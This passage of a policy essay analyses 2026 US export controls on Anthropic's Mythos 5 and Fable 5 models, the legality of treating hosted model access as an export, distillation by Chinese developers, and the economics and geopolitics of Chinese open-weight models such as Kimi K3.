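Lutnick partly reopened access on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for another four days. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if the aim was to control who used the model, because the approved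 organisations were known and most of Fable 5's customers weren't.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for tests.

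The order was therefore an effective threat, whatever its merits as a security measure, and other developers took notice. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the result as a "voluntary" review backed by the threat of immediate export controls. By mid-October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

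Anthropic supports giving the government power to block dangerous releases, but under a law with clear standards. It had reason to want such standards, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to a danger or punishing a company they dislike.

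### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the government had also used on Nvidia's H20 chip. Applying it to a model raised a legal question that chips don't raise, because no object or file leaves the country when a person in Toronto types a prompt and gets an answer from a server in Virginia.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best, since anyone with the file and enough chips has the whole technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly have affected the company's foreign engineers, including some who could have fixed the problem.

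Some of the models' answers might count as controlled "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use certain goods and software. Instructions for building a cyberattack tool could qualify. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already produce technical information covered by arms and dual-use rules, which officials wrote for single transfers between known parties. But Lutnick's letter named the models without specifying any type of answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

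Another question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model, since the user sees none of its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export.

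The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, so access gives away part of the technology. The essay answers by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer can run, which is translated from the source code programmers write. An expert can partly work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can be cheap and a competitor can benefit without recovering the original weights.

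Opponents also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give the Bureau authority over remote access. They argue that Congress would hardly need the bill if the Bureau already had that authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the Bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. When the Bureau restricted rented computing power in November, it required a licence for shipping the chips to the data centre, so it did not have to decide whether renting them out is an export.

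The order was also unusually broad. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to Canadians and Japanese as well. The export control statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before it identifies such a technology.

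Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and courts are usually reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies. The government could send a similar letter again and probably get the same result, because a company would have to comply long before a judge decided whether the letter was legal.

### How allies and competitors reacted

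In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed to handle a global crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash, and doesn't make the United States readier for one. The partial reopening on 26 June helped only American organisations.

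Sellers of other models took advantage of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one of Alibaba's, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The advertising clearly responded to the order, but frontier models take much longer than a day to build, so these releases would probably have come soon anyway.

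They also argue that barring foreigners cuts most engineers at American laboratories off from their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order didn't apply to them. Their point about customers is stronger. A government or business that lost a service for nearly three weeks has a reason to keep an alternative ready, even if it returns to Claude, and an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for that.

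Hospitals and banks can't make lithography machines, but they can switch to another model in days if they have prepared. This limits how much a government can demand by threatening to withhold a model. The threat works best against those who need the newest abilities, such as security teams rushing to fix flaws, and in June 2026 many of those teams worked for allies.

### Distillation

Even a lawful, well-designed ban on foreign users would not stop competitors from training their own models on a closed model's answers, because they can buy access through intermediaries in permitted countries. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000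 to DeepSeek.

These accusations rest mainly on the American companies' own records, and the companies would benefit from restrictions on their competitors. The volume is believable, though, because collecting that many answers is cheap. If each reply averaged 1,000 tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, 16 million replies would contain

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

That is about 0.1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. It would cost 240,000 dollars at 15 dollars per million tokens.

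DeepSeek found that distillation, in which a weaker model copies a stronger one, worked much better than letting the weaker model learn by trial and error. In January 2025 it fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The small model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by rewarding it for correct answers, the model solved 47 per cent.

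That experiment was about as favourable to distillation as possible, since DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and mathematics is easy to check. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) had earlier found less benefit. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style and at first impressed human judges, but they improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers hardly covered. Distillation seems to transfer particular skills well and general knowledge poorly. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much it added to their best models, because measuring this would require training the same model without the copied answers.

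American developers have made their models harder to copy. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its reasoning models' reasoning. It also asks some business customers for identification. Anthropic bars companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based, and looks for patterns of questions that suggest someone is collecting training data. These measures may already be working, as they reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. They also inconvenience honest users. Hidden reasoning makes a model's mistakes harder to check, and a researcher who sends thousands of systematic questions can be mistaken for a competitor.

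Controlling access to closed models is still useful despite distillation. A competitor can start distilling a model only once it is available, needs chips for its own training, and can't copy answers that the model refuses to give. Competitors also can't distil a model that its developer keeps internal. But a developer that sells its best model to millions of people should expect some of the model's abilities to reach competitors within months, whatever their nationality.

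### Proposed measures against Chinese open models

The accusations of copying led to a campaign in Washington to restrict the Chinese models themselves. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes administration officials' suggestions as retaliation for alleged distillation. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that some Chinese technology companies were certain to be added to the Entity List. In September, Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table" and that officials were considering making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

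These broad measures were still under discussion that September, but narrower bans already existed. Several American states and federal agencies had barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and members of Congress had proposed prohibiting federal agencies from buying any AI developed in China or other adversary countries. A government can easily justify such a ban for its own sensitive work, where a hidden flaw in a model could do serious damage, and the ban wouldn't affect private users much.

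The Entity List is poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published several models that Americans use freely. The listing may have made it harder for Z.ai to buy chips, but it didn't make its weights less appealing.

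Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to do any business with the developer. But the law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that a litigant has already argued that Fable 5's answers qualify. Someone who downloads free weights could make a similar argument, perhaps a better one, since the weights are already public. The government might instead use its powers over foreign information technology that enters the United States. The essay considers those powers a bad fit for Fable 5 because they are aimed at imports, but for the same reason they would be better suited to restricting a Chinese model.

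Liability for hosts would have the largest practical effect, since most users of the biggest open models depend on hosts to run them. An American host facing lawsuits might stop offering Chinese models even if no court had found one unsafe. Small businesses would lose cheap services, while a determined attacker could use a foreign host. The effect on national security is uncertain. Running a Chinese model on an American server doesn't send users' data to Beijing, and a company that lost this option might switch to the Chinese developer's own service if it were still allowed.

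Opponents of restrictions make different arguments. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese models. This is a good argument against restricting American developers, but it has little bearing on restricting Chinese ones inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that defenders should have both open and closed models and considers export controls ineffective. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks just as closed developers do. This last position addresses misuse most directly because it applies to dangerous models wherever they are made, though the requirement is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

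### Where a control can still bind

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Control is strongest before release, while one company holds the only copies. A government agency could test the model, require the removal of dangerous knowledge or forbid publication, and the company would have little choice but to comply. Only an agency in the company's own country has this power, so the United States can stop Meta from publishing a model but can't stop Moonshot, which is in China.

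Controlling models before release also depends on keeping their weights secure. A month-long government review achieves little if thieves copy the weights in the meantime. As Chatham House points out, restricting models just before release also doesn't slow the research that produces them, so a laboratory could keep using a withheld model to develop the next one.

Once a model's weights are published, hosting companies are the most useful place to apply rules, because they can still screen customers and requests. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but says the firms that provide access are often best placed to act. Seven companies sold access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on its first day, few enough for a regulator to contact. Foreign hosts may refuse to cooperate, but many need American chips, and a seller or government could make safeguards a condition of supply.

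Controlling chips restricts the use of a model less than its training. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes and Nvidia's B300 chip has 0.288 terabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least six chips, and one standard server with eight can run it. A small group could rent that server without coming near the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP. Lowering the limit enough to cover that group would also cover thousands of hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses.

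Export controls can do almost nothing about a model once people have downloaded it to their own hardware, and smaller models need very little equipment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

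## How chip controls and open models affect each other

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, the main target of American chip controls. The controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models. Published models may also weaken the controls, because anyone can download one without having the chips needed to train it.

### Whether the controls made China more open

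Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a connection in GitHub records. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers who want to adapt someone else's project usually start by copying its repository, the folder that holds the code. The researchers counted these copies in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

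Around these events, weekly copying of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per repository (about one extra copy for every seven repositories) in activity the researchers associated with China, and by 0.012 (about one for every 83) in activity they associated with the United States. The gap was widest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips. After October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on saving compute also grew relative to the number of American ones. These papers covered methods such as compressing models and running them on phones.

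Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their data can't support more than that. They had no record of where the programmers were, so they used the time of day, counting copies made in the first 18 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which the first 18 hours of the day include the whole European working day and the morning in New York, so a surge of interest in Germany would count as Chinese. The method probably doesn't explain a twelvefold difference, but it makes the exact numbers unreliable.

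Other events fell within the five weeks the researchers examined after each policy change. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's export rule, and that release alone could have led many people to copy repositories. The comparison of papers uses counts rather than shares, so the Chinese figure would have risen even if Chinese researchers had simply written more about every part of AI. Copying a repository is a way of using open software, so the copying doesn't explain why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to publish weights.

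Chinese companies had other reasons to publish. Their government was promoting open-source software long before October 2022. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to a 2015 strategy, and Webster finds the phrase "open source and openness" in the 2017 national AI plan (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause.

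Publishing weights is also a good way for a latecomer to enter a market. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and it was famous by the time Chinese developers had comparable models. Few foreign customers would have paid an unknown company in Hangzhou for a slightly weaker service, but many were willing to try a free model. Meta and the French company Mistral also published weights, though no export rule kept them from buying chips. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy add in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) that free models bring China prestige and undercut the revenue of American laboratories.

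Openness helps with hiring too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups that an open release could attract investors and staff.

The most convincing link between chip controls and open models is the shortage of chips for serving customers. Suppose a developer has enough chips for one million customers, and five million people want to use its model. If it keeps the weights private, it earns nothing from the other four million. If it publishes them, other companies can serve those people, and the developer's main loss is the existing customers who leave for a cheaper host. A chip shortage therefore makes openness less costly. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, go further and call Beijing's support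 for open weights a deliberate response to its lack of compute.

But a chip shortage can also push companies to close their models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a ChinaTalk report that some Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their newest weights private. ChinaTalk concluded that the laboratories would not be able to afford to give away models that were expensive to train. The controls probably strengthened a preference for openness that Chinese companies and officials already had, and many of China's open models would probably have been open without the controls.

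### What it takes to run Kimi K3

A user who downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoids the cost of training it, but running it still takes serious hardware. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", the groups of weights that specialise in different inputs, but any of them may be needed next. The computer therefore has to keep all 1.56 terabytes in fast memory. Dividing the size of the file by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number of chips that can hold it. For Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes, that is

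1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, so at least 20 chips

Real systems are larger, because users' conversations also take up memory and most servers hold eight chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of setting up the model, describes a two-server system in which the weights filled about 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes. AMD recommends one server with eight of its MI355X chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, ran K3 on four servers of older H100s.

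| Chip | Memory (GB) | Fewest chips that can hold K3 | Chips in the system described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 12 | 16 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 | 6 | 8 |

Hyperstack's system costs $64 an hour. Using it eight hours a day for 250 working days a year would cost $128,000, and running it continuously would cost about $560,000 a year. A university, a large hospital or a government ministry can afford that, and so can a well-funded criminal group. A small clinic probably can't, but it can buy answers from a company that hosts the model.

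Serving many people at once takes more chips. Thunder Compute, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 for a commercial service. At 40,000 dollars each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, the chips alone would cost about 2.6 million dollars. A country that wanted to offer K3 to its whole population would need many such systems, and would have to buy most of the chips from American companies or rent them.

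Chinese organisations can run K3 on chips they already have. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so three servers with 24 chips in total could hold the model. China had imported roughly 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, enough for about 60,000 copies if their owners used them for nothing else. The chip controls can't keep a Chinese ministry or army unit from using a model like K3.

Open models therefore weaken a threat to cut off American AI services much more than a threat to cut off chips. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, a good open model raises V(out), what a country can earn without the hegemon's inputs, mainly when the input withheld is AI services. It may even strengthen the threat to cut off chips, because a country that builds its public services on a downloaded model needs chips to keep them running. Bostrom similarly thought that publishing algorithms would favour whoever could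 buy computing power.

Published models also help developers who want to train their own. NTIA warned in 2024 that they could undercut the aim of the chip controls, noting that leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2. A developer with few chips can start from a published model and use its compute to improve it. It can also leave some of that work to outsiders. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions modified by outsiders, and found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. Some of that advantage must come from picking the best of so many attempts, and it shrank as models got larger, so Moonshot can expect less outside help with K3 than Alibaba gets with its small models.

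Open weights may eventually weaken the hardware chokepoint by giving Chinese chipmakers a popular product to support. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released another model the following spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so nobody has to buy Huawei's hardware to use DeepSeek. Huawei also can't make enough chips for China, let alone for export.

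### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese models have been the most used on the marketplace OpenRouter for 29 weeks in a row, according to People's Daily, a state newspaper. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 they processed 119.1 trillion tokens there. That is about 17 trillion a day, whereas People's Daily puts daily use inside China at more than 500 trillion. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its customers are mostly programmers who compare prices and switch easily. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that use. A cheap model can also process many tokens while earning little.

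Chinese models have a similar lead in downloads, though download counts have different weaknesses as evidence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than American ones. But programs often download the same model repeatedly, and many people who download a model never use it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March, and Just Security put the number at over 200,000 in August. A derived model is better evidence of use than a download because someone has changed it, but the change may be as small as compressing the file.

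Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models in their research at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries mention models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek.

Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage American companies from naming Chinese models, and that the patents understate how much those companies use them. This is plausible, but publication delays may also explain part of the gap. The American patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so few inventions that used DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, could have appeared by the summer of 2026. The patents therefore don't show whether American businesses avoid Chinese models or use them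 without saying so.

Governments outside the two leading countries rely heavily on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 language-model projects whose method it gives, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. The base model can be American, European or Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, used the Chinese model Qwen as the base for a model specialising in Southeast Asian languages, released in late 2025.

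### Influence and independence

A government that builds on a downloaded model gets protection against its supplier. Neither Beijing nor Washington can switch that model off the way Washington in effect switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The developer of an open model still keeps some influence over its users. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so a school or broadcaster that uses one may pass on Beijing's view of Taiwan without intending to. Fine-tuning can change such answers if the user notices them. A country that wants up-to-date abilities also depends on the developer for each new release, with no guarantee that the next one will be open.

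Sharma sees a larger danger in the products that surround the weights, and compares them with the telephone networks that Huawei and ZTE built in developing countries. In 2006, Chinese state banks lent Ethiopia the money for a ZTE network. Ethiopia got the network without having to liberalise its economy, but lost so much bargaining power that it later brought in Huawei as a second supplier. Sharma argues that AI suppliers give the model away and earn money and influence from cloud services, chips and training. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Huawei has opened data centres in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan.

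The comparison with telephone networks fits the services around the models better than the models themselves. Replacing a national telephone network costs billions, and the United States is still paying to remove Huawei's equipment from rural areas, but a ministry can usually move its software to another model within months. Sharma concedes that the dependence is shallow so far, and that Southeast Asian developers deliberately use both American and Chinese models. It would deepen if a country's engineers, tools and fine-tuned models all came to rely on one family of models.

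The US government also has influence through chips. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would only replace one dependence with another. That is right about future models and hardware, but a European company that has downloaded Qwen is still in a safer position than one that relies entirely on a closed foreign service.

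### Beijing's choice

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster warns against treating this as unconditional support, because Xi's next point was about security and control. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Reuters had reported nine days earlier that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included a ban on public release.

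Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models because dissidents could use them. Webster doubts it, since the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks the risk of attacks on Chinese computer systems is a more likely reason for restrictions. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release. In August, Webster could still cite tests in which Chinese models were far behind at hacking. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which weakens that reason for leaving open models unrestricted.

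On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country.

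One part of *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, from China's Ministry of Commerce took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Public comments closed on 15 November.

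The announcement exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, which is sensible because nobody could withdraw it. The exemption does not cover new releases. Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that the Shanghai developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered several recent and forthcoming models for open release and licensing abroad. The state-linked account reported the same of DeepSeek and described the two companies as having "obtained" the right to publish. Registration intended to collect information can become a permit requirement if officials are slow to accept the forms. So far registration has not stopped publication, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that release on 5 November.

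Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers freely publish basic models, officials review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models stay in China. Such a system would fit both the speech and the draft. Its weakness is that officials would need good tests to decide which tier a model belongs in, and CNAS points out that a model approved by mistake would spread around the world.

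American chip controls give Beijing a reason to keep Chinese models open, even if it worries about their misuse. If the models were closed, foreigners could still use them as a service, but Chinese companies would have to supply the computing power, which is scarce at home and now harder to rent abroad. Moonshot couldn't serve many of the customers who now run its K3 model on an American host, so they would have to switch to another company's model.

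If the policy changed, foreign users would mainly lose access to new models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (Vivek Chilukuri, CNAS, October 2026) describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights and considers what it means for countries that want their own AI. Governments that have built on Qwen would keep what they have, but a national model based on a 2026 release would gradually fall behind, and its owners would have to find another base model or pay to train their own.

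### Washington's choice

The United States can support open models of its own or try to keep its best work closed, and it has done some of both. The Department of Energy has started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme for open models in scientific research, while the most capable American models remain closed. In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, the signatories argue that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, and not on a single frontier model. Several signatories would benefit directly. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Microsoft rents out the computers to run them on.

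Just Security accepts that export controls can delay a competitor, but argues that the country whose models everyone builds on will have lasting influence over technical standards and security. Sharma agrees that Washington should compete for those users, but thinks its offer is poor because American laboratories treat open models as a side project. Sharma wants the United States to offer good open models with affordable compute and loans.

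The chip controls are a reason to keep the leading models closed. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used about 19 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's updated V3. If OpenAI published GPT-5's weights, Chinese developers would get a model that the controls are supposed to make difficult for them to train. They could study, fine-tune and distil it without limits. They would still lack the chips to train its successor, but they would start from a better position.

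That objection is much weaker for an American model that is about as good as the best open-weight model already available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was roughly such a model in August 2025, and it gave Chinese developers little they didn't already have. A government could pay companies to publish models at that level regularly, which would give foreign users an alternative to Qwen without releasing the most advanced American models. Companies have little reason to do this unpaid, because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a free model of that quality would compete with what they sell.

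Whether withholding an open model reduces misuse also depends on the alternatives. Suppose 100 criminals would use a certain American open model, and 90 of them would switch to an equally capable Chinese one if the American model were withheld. Withholding it would stop at most ten of them. Those who switched might face fewer obstacles, since CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Chip controls could shift risk in a similar way. If they make Chinese developers more likely to publish their models, they slow China's progress but also put more powerful models where nobody can monitor them. The size of that effect is unknown because the evidence that the controls caused the openness is weak.

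The displacement argument depends on users having an equally good Chinese model to switch to. It is strong for models at or below the level of K3.1 Pro. It doesn't justify publishing an American model that is well ahead of every open one, because a criminal couldn't get the same abilities elsewhere. It would also weaken if Beijing began to hold back its most dangerous models, since an American restriction would then keep those abilities from more people. Each government's restrictions on open release would therefore do more good if the other had similar ones. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue and an incident-reporting channel for advanced AI in September 2026, which would give them a place to compare the tests and thresholds they use before a release.
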